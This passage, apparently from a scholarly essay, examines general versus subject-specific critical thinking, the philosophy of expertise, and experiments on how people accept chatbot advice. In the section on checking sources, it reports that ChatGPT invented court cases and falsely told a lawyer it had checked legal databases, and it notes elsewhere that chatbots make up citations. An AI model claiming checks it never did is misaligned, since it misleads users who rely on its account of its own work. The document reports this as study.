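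Tim Moore later defended a similar position with interviews. He asked academics in philosophy, history and literary studies, about six in each field, what being critical meant in their work. A philosopher talked about whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given, a historian about building a picture of the past from sources, and a literary scholar about how a text comes to have value. Moore concluded that "critical thinking" is a loose label for several ways of thinking. Davies (2006), in *An 'infusion' approach to critical thinking*, had already accused him of offering a false choice between general skills and the practices of each discipline, arguing that students can learn general principles of inference and then learn how historians or physicists apply them. Davies (2013), in *Critical thinking and the disciplines reconsidered*, adds that the interviews establish only how some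 academics use a phrase. Even if people in China and the United States talk about human rights differently, Davies argues, there may still be universal human rights.

Davies then makes the stronger claim that general reasoning captures everything critical in a discipline's way of thinking. He tests this on the opening of Albert Camus's novel *L'Étranger*, whose narrator isn't sure whether his mother died today or yesterday. He diagrams the reader's reasoning: a loving son would know when his mother died and would express regret, this man does neither, and so he is insensitive. The diagram is clear, but its premises about how sons behave come from experience of people. A reader can use logic to get from those premises to the conclusion, but not to check whether they are true, just as logic could not settle whether the missile would deter a war.

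Davies's next example is a passage that he attributes to Shakespeare's *Hamlet*. The argument is that all men must die, that Hamlet is a man, and that he must therefore die and go before God. Davies analyses the argument correctly, but the passage is a pastiche that does not appear in *Hamlet*, and one of its phrases, "the most unkindest cut of all", comes from *Julius Caesar*. A reader who did not know the plays could analyse every step of the argument and still believe that Shakespeare wrote the passage.

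### The empirical argument

If general reasoning skills exist, people who learn them in one subject should be able to use them in another. Psychologists call this transfer. *The Viability of General Critical Thinking Instruction*, an appendix to a teaching handbook, compares a general course in critical thinking to a golfer's practice tee. A golfer who learns to swing there can play on any golf course, while one who has learned on a single course may have trouble on others. The comparison assumes that the same basic swing works on every course, and McPeck denied that reasoning has a comparable basic skill.

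McPeck cites several psychologists to support his claim. J. P. Guilford concluded in 1956 that problems are too varied for all problem solving to share a common core. Jonathan Evans, reviewing research on deduction in 1982, found that how well people reason depends heavily on what they are reasoning about. But Evans added, in the passage McPeck quotes, that some evidence suggests people can reason correctly in contexts where they have no relevant experience.

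McPeck also explained poor transfer by arguing that the more subjects a principle covers, the less it helps with any of them. "Don't contradict yourself" applies to every subject but gives a historian almost no help. Adler answers that a truism is useless only to people who already follow it, and many students do not. In a study that Davies describes, 57 college students had to tell supported claims from unsupported ones. One item was the argument that people should be allowed only two biological children because children are small. You don't need to know any demography to see that this is a bad reason, yet the students' accuracy before training was only 66%.

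Willingham (2008), a cognitive psychologist, largely sides with McPeck in *Critical Thinking*, the best-known summary of the evidence. He argues that people pay attention to a problem's surface, such as its story, and miss the structure it shares with other problems. In one experiment, participants had to work out the size of a marching band with between 45 and 200 members. When the band lined up in rows of 12, 8 or 3, one musician was left over, but in rows of 5 no one was left over. The number must be one more than a multiple of 24, the least common multiple of 12, 8 and 3, and the only such number in the range that is divisible by 5 is 145.

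The participants had just read a worked solution that used the same method on a problem about buying vegetables for a garden, but only 19% applied it to the band. When the experimenters told participants that the two problems were similar, 35% succeeded. Some people had evidently missed the resemblance, but most could not use the method even after the experimenters pointed it out.

Willingham takes this as evidence that thinking depends on domain knowledge, but it does not fit McPeck's version of that claim very well. The band and garden problems are both mathematics problems, so transfer failed within one subject. The participants lacked practice with one type of problem, which is much narrower than a school subject, so a person can know a subject fairly well and still fail to recognise a familiar problem in it.

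Helpful knowledge may also come from outside any subject. In another experiment, American and Chinese students had to work out how to explore a cave without getting lost, using only items such as a flashlight and a bag. The answer is to fill the bag with sand and leave a trail. About 75% of the American students solved it, compared with 25% of the Chinese students. The researchers suggested that the Americans remembered Hansel and Gretel, who leave a trail in the forest. Chinese students did better than Americans on a puzzle that resembled a Chinese folk tale.

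Willingham also describes a case of successful transfer. Researchers taught children in second, third and fourth grade to change only one factor at a time in an experiment. The children practised on materials such as springs, and seven months later they could apply the rule to different materials with a different experimenter, although the older children did so more reliably. The rule was general, but the children knew they were designing an experiment, which probably reminded them to use it. To apply it well, they would also need to know which factors might matter. For example, someone comparing reaction times between groups has to match the groups for age, because age affects speed.

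In a footnote, Willingham makes an exception for scientists with doctorates. He says they are better than other people at applying critical reasoning to a wide range of content, including content they do not know well, though they still make mistakes with unfamiliar problems. This somewhat weakens McPeck's claim because it suggests that a fairly general skill exists. It also somewhat weakens the case for general courses, because the scientists presumably developed the skill through years of work in one field. Alternatively, they may already have reasoned well and become scientists partly for that reason.

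### Trials of critical thinking courses

Willingham found that programmes designed to teach thinking had modest benefits. Students improved on problems like those they had practised, but the benefit shrank quickly as the problems became less similar. Many of the studies were also weak. Two researchers looked for evaluations of Philosophy for Children, a discussion-based programme, and found eight that met minimal standards, only one of which was peer-reviewed. They had doubts about three. Of the other five, three measured reasoning, and two of those reported significant gains.

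Philip Abrami and colleagues collected much more evidence in *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions* (2008), which combined 117 studies with 20,698 participants. Instruction raised critical thinking scores by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average student who received it would score higher than about 63% of those who did not. The gain was real but small, and it varied a great deal from study to study.

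Abrami and colleagues sorted the courses into Ennis's four types, which differ in whether students learn a subject and whether the teacher states the general principles openly.

| Type of course | What students get | Average effect (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| General | Principles of critical thinking, without a subject | 0.38 |
| Infusion | A subject, with the principles made explicit | 0.54 |
| Immersion | A subject, with the principles left implicit | 0.09 |
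| Mixed | A general course combined with infusion or immersion | 0.94 |

These figures suggest that general courses do some good and that teaching a subject without explicit principles does almost none. They support Davies's position over either extreme. But the studies also differed in their students, teachers and tests, so the type of course may not explain the gaps. In a later review, *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (2015), Abrami and colleagues included only experiments and quasi-experiments that had used standardised tests. The average across 341 effect sizes was 0.30, close to the earlier figure, but the differences between the four types of course were smaller and not statistically significant. The case for mixed courses is therefore weaker than the 2008 table suggests.

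The poor result for immersion is weaker evidence against McPeck than it seems, because he wanted schools to do more than teach subjects in the ordinary way. He wanted history students to study the philosophy of history too, including how historians judge testimony and what makes an explanation acceptable. That would make the principles explicit and bring his proposal closer to infusion.

McPeck would also have rejected the tests. When Ennis told him that the dispute was now empirical, he replied that they disagreed about what would count as evidence. He compared them to a Freudian and a behaviourist judging whether a patient is cured. The Freudian looks for inner harmony and the behaviourist for a change in behaviour, so no neutral test can decide between them. In McPeck's view, anyone who uses a standardised test of general reasoning already assumes that such a general ability exists, which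 is the point in dispute. David and Linda Annis used one to find out whether philosophy courses improve critical thinking, and got no significant results. McPeck compared this to measuring sweetness with a yardstick.

His objection applies to some of the strongest results in favour of general courses. Davies reports a comparison by Solon of three groups of students who began with similar scores on a critical thinking test. One group had 40 hours of general instruction and more than 80 hours of homework, another had 10 hours of general instruction within a psychology course, and the third had none. The first group did best afterwards and the third worst. Davies also cites a 12-week course at the University of Melbourne in which students drew diagrams of arguments and gained 0.83 standard deviations on a similar kind of test. In both cases students practised general reasoning and then took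 a test of it, so we can't tell from either result whether they became better at judging claims about history or medicine.

McPeck could not consistently dismiss all such evidence, because he himself relied on psychologists' experiments that found little transfer. If laboratory tasks can show that reasoning depends on content, they can in principle also show that some reasoning does not. Adler proposes avoiding the dispute over tests by checking whether students who take a critical thinking course do better in their other courses. Historians would then judge the history essays by their own standards. McPeck wanted the criteria for good thinking to come from the different fields, so he should have accepted this kind of evidence.

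### The claim that survives

In his 1990 book, McPeck conceded that critical thinking courses may help students who need remedial teaching, that the disciplines could benefit from much of the material, and that his disagreement with the standard approach was largely about how to teach. He still denied that there is a single general skill, and Adler agrees with him.

A weaker claim than McPeck's withstands the objections, namely that subject knowledge is necessary for some critical judgements but not all, and sufficient for none. Judging the missile argument requires it. So did Hart's decision about the fluids, because he could not have learned from training in logic what a dialysis catheter implied. Judging the claim about small children does not require it, and neither do some of the other checks that an outsider can make on an expert's advice.

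*Critical Thinking in the Armchair, the Classroom, and the Lab* describes a prominent biologist who reasoned badly despite his expertise. He said on television that releasing a genetically altered bacterium to protect potato crops from freezing would almost certainly have no important environmental effects, because the genetic change was small. A viewer who knew no biology could have noticed that this reason did not support his conclusion, since small causes can have large effects, but could not have said whether the bacterium was safe.

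A defender of McPeck might reply that the biologist did not really know his subject, since a good ecologist would never reason like that. This reply saves the claim by counting good reasoning as part of subject knowledge, but it makes it trivial that people with subject knowledge judge well. It also means that nobody can tell from a person's degrees or years of experience whether they have that knowledge. Willingham notes that physicians, despite their long and specialised training, are known to discount or misread new information that conflicts with a diagnosis they already have in mind.

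General training has the opposite weakness. It can remind people to question a claim without giving them the means to judge it. Most participants in the band experiment, for example, failed even with the hint. A reminder to be critical could therefore make people only more suspicious of AI advice in general, so that they reject correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

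## Philosophy of expertise: how to judge advice in a field one does not know

Most people who take expert advice can't judge it on its merits. Adam Hart's patient couldn't check his reasoning about her kidneys. If McPeck was right that critical thinking needs knowledge of the subject, an outsider can apparently only accept or refuse the advice. Philosophers of expertise have asked whether the outsider can judge the adviser instead.

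### Rational dependence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts with things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He argues that if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something, then B has good reasons to believe it too, even if B could not have done A's research, can't assess it and might not understand it. Otherwise, he says, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew.

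Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. A layperson can raise an objection with an expert, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one, so the layperson may have to drop an objection that still seems right. He allowed exceptions for experts who are biased, lying or protecting their colleagues. He also thought experts depend on one another in the same way, citing for example a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

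The difficulty is how B can know that A is an expert. Hardwig admitted that a layperson can expose only the more obvious quacks, and that asking other experts about A extends B's dependence to them. He also denied that B's reasons for trusting A are evidence for the claim itself, which *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes. If a doctor's diagnoses are usually right, today's diagnosis is more likely to be right, so the doctor's record seems to be evidence for it.

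### Five kinds of evidence about an adviser

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that Hardwig made the layperson's trust look blind. He considered a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice might have:

- the arguments each expert offers
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by other authorities, including degrees and licences
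- signs of interest or bias
- each expert's track record

The novice needs this evidence because many of experts' claims are esoteric, meaning that an outsider can't tell whether they are true. Claims that an outsider can check are exoteric.

Goldman was writing about people, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an adviser in the same sense. They usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack, according to *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. By contrast, Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that a system can be an authority if it is better placed than the user to get the answer right.

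For someone deciding whether to believe an answer, this dispute matters less than it seems. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, thinks that chatbots can't be sincere because they have no beliefs. But he also believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, and the website has no beliefs either. He needs to know how likely a chatbot's output is to be true, and Goldman's five kinds of evidence are for judging that.

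### Arguments and fluency

An outsider usually can't follow an expert's argument well enough to judge it, but Goldman thought they could learn something from how experts debate. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. He gave much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without knowing much. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

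Both signs are weaker still with a chatbot. It can produce a rebuttal to almost any point and will usually argue the other side if asked, so having the last word is poor evidence that it is right. Magnus notes that if someone writes like a physicist, we take this as some reason to believe them about physics. That makes sense for people, who normally pick up the style while learning the subject. But a language model learns to predict words from large collections of text, so it can reproduce the style of a physics paper even where its physics is wrong. Fluent writing is therefore little reason to trust a chatbot's answer, though garbled writing is still a reason to doubt it.

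Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs of failure that people show, such as hesitation and self-doubt. This claim is too strong for current chatbots, which often give caveats and reasons. But a caveat helps the reader only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones, and nobody can tell from a single conversation whether it does.

### Agreement between two models

People who doubt one chatbot's answer can ask another. Goldman showed that a second opinion is worth something only if it is at least partly independent of the first. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first adviser asserts it, and Y the event that the second does. After hearing both, you should multiply your odds on H by

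[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The left-hand ratio measures how much evidence the first adviser's assertion provides, and the right-hand ratio measures how much the second adviser's agreement adds. If the second is a blind follower who repeats whatever the first asserts, both probabilities on the right are 1 and the agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if the follower agrees only 80% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to agree whether the first adviser is right or wrong.

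Suppose a chatbot warns of an interaction between two drugs in 90% of cases where there is one and in 30% of cases where there isn't. If you start at even odds, its warning raises them to 3 to 1, so you should be 75% confident that the drugs interact. The same warning from a second chatbot that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently would raise this to 90%. But if the second chatbot repeats 95% of the first one's true warnings and 76% of its false ones, its agreement raises your confidence only to 79%.

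Two chatbots from different companies may well be closer to this last case than to two independent sources. Magnus notes that the major chatbots train on large parts of the internet, so a mistake that is common online can turn up in both. Web pages may not provide an independent check either. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated all or part of about 9% of US news articles.

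In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. For example, if a follower is good at choosing whom to follow, his choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable. A chatbot that searched the web and picked the better of two sources would likewise add some evidence, but the user would need to know that it had chosen well.

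Disagreement between chatbots is often more useful than agreement, because when two chatbots contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the user can see this without knowing the subject.

### Appraisals and interests

Goldman treated degrees and licences as a form of agreement, because established experts grant them to people who have mastered the field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are benchmark scores and regulatory approvals. A medical examination tests only a little of what a doctor must know. It works because people who can answer its questions have usually learned the rest during the same training, and we can't assume that of a language model. Magnus points out that a chatbot may also change between conversations as its engineers retrain or adjust it. An appraisal may therefore describe a version that no longer exists. The outsider also still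 has to decide which appraisers to trust, which Levy regards as the original problem again.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange suggests that AI systems may do better here because they work without social or economic pressures. But the companies that build them have economic interests, and they choose the training data and human feedback that shape the answers. A chatbot's user knows that its maker has interests but usually not which answers they affect, whereas a reader of a drug company's study knows which drug to be suspicious about.

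### Track record

Goldman thought that an adviser's past record might be the novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes check this record without expert knowledge, because a statement that only experts can assess today (esoteric) may become one that anyone can assess later (exoteric). Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in the next century, but anyone who is there on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, you can tell whether an air conditioner works after a repair without knowing how to repair one.

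Checking the results is a good way to judge some AI advice. If a chatbot corrects a spreadsheet formula, you can often test the new formula on a case where you know the answer. Levy uses car repairs to show the method's limits. You can tell that your new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a patient who recovers after taking a chatbot's advice doesn't know whether she would have recovered without it.

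A good record in one subject may be little evidence of reliability in another. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgement on questions outside their field, and Levy thinks we should regard these judgements as unreliable when they conflict with the specialists'. People can often tell when a human expert has left her field, as when a cardiologist gives tax advice, but this is harder with a chatbot, which answers questions about hearts and taxes in the same style. Magnus argues that a single reliability figure for chatbots would make no sense, because the error rate depends on the system, the date, the topic and the wording of the question.

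Suppose an accountant tests a chatbot on tax law and finds it right 19 times out of 20. She has learned a lot about its tax advice but little about its medical advice. Her knowledge of how it fails may carry over better. If it invented a court case to support an answer, the cause is probably how it produces references rather than anything about tax, so she should check its medical references too.

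Levy concludes that a novice who doesn't know whom to trust can't work it out from any of the five kinds of evidence, because applying them well takes knowledge of the field. Climate sceptics also have rebuttals, credentialed supporters and accusations of bias, and a novice can't easily tell that theirs are worse. People use the evidence to find more sources like the ones they already trust, whether those are good or bad.

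His argument is strongest for long-running public disputes, some of which people dishonestly prolong. But experts agree on many of the questions people ask chatbots, and the only doubt is whether the chatbot's answer matches the experts' view. An outsider can often check this if they can recognise a reliable textbook or professional body.

### How far to defer

Even when a system has a good record, the user has to decide how much weight to give their own view. Some philosophers hold that an authority's verdict should replace the layperson's reasons altogether, a position called preemptionism. If the authority is more reliable than the layperson, any compromise between their judgements risks making the layperson less accurate.

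Lange rejects preemptionism for AI. He thinks that users should treat the output as one reason among others, deferring to a reliable system by default but withholding or reconsidering deference in four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
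- the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider

The dialysis catheter that Hart found could be a reason of the last kind, but it took a nurse's knowledge to see that it mattered. An outsider can notice a disagreement more easily, but can't always tell whether the other authority is comparably reliable. With a general chatbot, it may also be unclear where the validated domain ends. The rule is sensible, but experts can apply it much better than novices.

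### One answer with four errors

An invented example shows how far an outsider can get without knowing the subject. A woman who weighs 70 kg is in hospital with low blood pressure, and her son asks a chatbot about her treatment. The answer makes four claims:

- Sepsis causes low blood pressure and she has low blood pressure, so she has sepsis.
- She needs 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight, which comes to 2,400 ml.
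- A 2019 trial, for which the chatbot gives a title and a journal, found that this halves the death rate.
- International guidelines recommend a central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart) of 8 to 12 mmHg.

The son can catch both errors with general reasoning. The diagnosis doesn't follow, because other things also cause low blood pressure. He doesn't need to know what they are to see this, since the same reasoning would prove that everyone with a fever has malaria. He can also do the multiplication, which gives 2,100 ml.

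If a chatbot cites a medical trial that does not exist, careful reading will not reveal this, but a search for the title probably will. Subject knowledge helps less than one might expect, because no doctor knows every trial. Magnus recounts how a court fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no means of doing. Many chatbots can now search the web, but opening the source yourself is still safer.

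The guideline is harder to check. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group that publishes sepsis treatment guidelines, recommended this target in 2012, so a search for the source would seem to confirm the answer. The 2016 edition dropped the target after large trials found that treatment built around such targets did not save more lives. A sepsis specialist would know this. The son could learn it by looking for a later edition, but nothing in the answer gives him a reason to look.

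| Error | General reasoning | Source check | Subject knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid inference | Catches it | Not needed | Catches it |
| Arithmetic slip | Catches it | Not needed | Only if the expert redoes the sum |
| Source that does not exist | Misses it | Catches it | Sometimes catches it |
| Outdated standard | Misses it | Only if the reader looks for a newer version | Catches it |

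Correcting all four errors would not make the advice safe. If the woman is on dialysis, 2,100 ml of fluid may be nearly as dangerous as 2,400 ml, and her son may not think to mention the dialysis. Finding an error also does not prove that all the advice is wrong. She may well have sepsis, and her son could reject a correct diagnosis if he dismisses the whole answer because of an arithmetic error.

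### Tests of what outsiders can do

In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge the reliability of unfamiliar websites. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Historians often considered both reliable, and most students preferred the College.

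The historians and students tended to stay on the site and judge it by features such as its design, name and references. The fact-checkers soon left it and opened new tabs to see what other sources said about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. This method worked without any knowledge of paediatrics. The historians judge sources for a living, but their skill with documents did not reliably carry over to websites. With only 45 participants, the study was too small to estimate precisely how large these differences are in general.

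Lateral reading is harder with a chatbot, because there may be no organisation to look up. The reader has to search for the claim itself or open the sources the chatbot cites. Marchal and colleagues want technical systems that record where information came from, which would make this easier. But the reader would still have to recognise a good source, and Levy's point about extending existing trust applies here.

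Searching helps much less with hard technical questions. *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) contains 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same fields answered 65% correctly. People who had or were studying for doctorates in other fields answered 34% correctly, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over half an hour per question. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%.

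The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because the specialists tried to write questions that outsiders could not answer by searching. The participants also had to find the answers rather than judge someone else's. Levy suggests that choosing between competing answers may take less expertise than producing one, so an outsider might do better with two experts' answers to compare.

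When GPQA appeared, specialists were well ahead of AI systems, and GPT-4 scored 39%, but specialists no longer have that lead. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of the questions, specialists whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored about 70%, and Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A specialist who overruled such a system on these questions could easily lower her score. But each question has one agreed answer and comes with the information needed to reach it, whereas Hart had to examine his patient to find the fact that mattered most.

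## Experiments with the general public

People without expertise in a subject can catch some of a chatbot's mistakes by checking its arithmetic or logic. In experiments, though, most people who ask a chatbot for an answer accept it even when it is wrong and they could have checked it.

### Wrong answers to short puzzles

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Working out the correct answer, 5 cents, takes no specialist knowledge.

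In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory, and 238 of them could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. Those with access consulted it on just over half the questions and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

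Participants rejected 20.2% of the wrong advice and 7.3% of the right advice, which is better than chance. But even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer had then found the right one, judging advice this way would beat accepting all of it only if the chatbot were right less than about 73% of the time.

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Shaw and Nave did not record what people thought before they consulted it. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points. That drop is an average that includes the 47% of questions on which people did not consult the chatbot. If the wrong advice affected only people who asked for it, it lowered their accuracy by 14.3 / 0.528, or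 about 27 points. So in 100 consultations where the chatbot was wrong, people followed it in about 80, but would probably have been wrong in about 53 of those without it.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

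Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, the deliberate use of a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they hold that AI now influences decisions as much as the other two systems, but seven puzzles are not enough to establish this.

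The experiments do not show how much people scrutinised the answers either. When people consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they followed it in 73.2% of cases across the three experiments, and Shaw and Nave counted all of these as surrender. That would include someone who worked through the bat-and-ball problem, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot gave the same answer. In another 19.7% of cases, people rejected the wrong answer and gave the right one. Shaw and Nave counted these as offloading, although the people may have done all the thinking themselves. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong.

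People can also doubt an AI's advice and follow it anyway. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment with money at stake in which simply knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, often at a cost to themselves and to third parties. Examining the advice more closely would not have been enough for these people, since they had already formed a different view.

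### Time limits, payment and feedback

In their second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave about half the participants only 30 seconds per question. In their third, with 450 people, they paid about half the participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them after each question whether they had been right.

| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
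|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

People under a time limit followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, though the limit's effect on this difference was not statistically significant. Payment and feedback had a much clearer effect. With them, people rejected more than twice as much wrong advice and followed slightly more right advice, so they became better at telling the two apart rather than more suspicious in general.

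Because the same people received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which helped. Feedback may have mattered a great deal, since it revealed that the chatbot was often wrong. Even with both, people got only 45.5% of the questions right when the chatbot had the wrong answer, compared with 64.2% on a question they had to answer without it.

In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often, and those who trusted AI more followed it more often. Reasoning ability seems to help people resist wrong advice on puzzles like these, where the question contains everything needed to check the answer.

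### Wrong answers about films

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People can't work out such details by reasoning. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

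Across five experiments, 3,132 people each tried to answer six of these questions, and they could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. In the first experiment, people withheld 36% of their answers without AI and 6% when they could consult one. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had saved. This time, people withheld 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

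In the other three experiments, half the participants could earn a bonus. They gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for withholding an answer. In the third experiment people also rated their confidence, in the fourth they saw a reminder of the bonus with every question, and in the fifth the AI's answer appeared without their asking.

| Experiment | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
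|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no bonus | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, bonus | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no bonus | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, bonus | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no bonus | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, bonus | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Because the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random, the fall in right answers means that some people who had the AI gave up an answer they knew, or never tried to remember it. People with the AI were also far more confident. In the third experiment, average confidence without a bonus was 75.9 out of 100 for people who had the AI and 29.6 for those who did not.

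The bonus raised accuracy among people with AI in all three experiments, but among people without AI only in the third. One reason is that people with AI asked for less advice when they were offered a bonus. They consulted the AI on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in the third experiment, and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the fourth. In the fifth, they could not avoid seeing the advice, so they must have overruled it more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the bonus's effect on how often people withheld answers, but they found no significant evidence of this.

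They argue that because the advice was usually wrong, people's willingness to answer can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This doesn't follow, because the participants didn't know the advice was usually wrong. Someone who has mostly had good answers from chatbots has some reason to expect another one. Under the bonus scheme, answering a question pays if you are more than 50% likely to be right, and people with both AI and a bonus rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. If they believed that, answering was reasonable, and their mistake was to trust the AI on this kind of question.

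People without AI also withheld few of their answers (21%) when a bonus was at stake, even though their average confidence was only 37.7. They therefore probably answered many questions that they expected to get wrong.

These results are weak evidence of how much harm AI does in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the questions to make it fail. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right about the other films. Accepting answers just as readily from one of those models might have raised people's scores. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the advice is usually right.

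The AI also gave almost no correct advice, so accuracy would have improved even if the bonus had simply made people distrust everything it produced. Shaw and Nave's third experiment is better evidence that incentives can help, because it mixed correct and wrong advice, and people followed more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice.

### People who know the subject

These experiments did not measure what participants knew about the subject. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) compared people who had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects, with people who knew little or nothing about it. The 116 participants looked at 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a species label that supposedly came from an AI. An entomologist had written the labels, 19 right and 21 wrong, and had highlighted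 the parts of each photograph that she would use to identify the animal. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others all the wrong ones. Participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

The entomologists who saw the wrong labels first had lower average trust than every other group. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to a bad first impression, but someone who tracked the system's record perfectly would have shown the same pattern. Participants rated their trust at eight points. Averaged over those points, the share of labels that had been right so far was about 80% for people who saw the right labels first and about 17% for those who saw the wrong ones first. The novices' average trust did not differ significantly between the two orders, which suggests they missed many of the errors.

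The change in trust during the experiment is better evidence that first impressions last. Trust changed most among the entomologists who saw the right labels first, for whom the system's running accuracy fell from 100% to 47.5%. Trust changed significantly less among those who saw the wrong labels first, although running accuracy rose by a similar amount for them, from zero to 47.5%. An expert who notices a system's early errors may therefore be slow to notice that it has improved, or slow to forgive the errors.

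Since most of the novices were studying computing, the two groups probably differed in AI literacy as well as knowledge of insects. The participants only rated the labels and never had to act on them, so the experiment measured trust rather than reliance.

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) combined an online experiment on chess advice with a survey and found that people with more expertise trusted the AI less. Such distrust would be useful if the program had been set up to suggest bad moves, but the best chess programs have beaten the best human players for years, so a strong player who distrusts one is likely to do worse as a result.

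### Giving people the knowledge

Experts differ from novices in many ways besides what they know, including how confident they are. Researchers can isolate the effect of knowledge by giving it to some novices and not others. *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (Dikmen and Burns, 2022) used this approach in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, in which investors fund loans to individual borrowers. The participants were not experts in lending, and an AI assistant helped them choose their investments. Some participants were given access to knowledge that expert decision makers had identified as useful.

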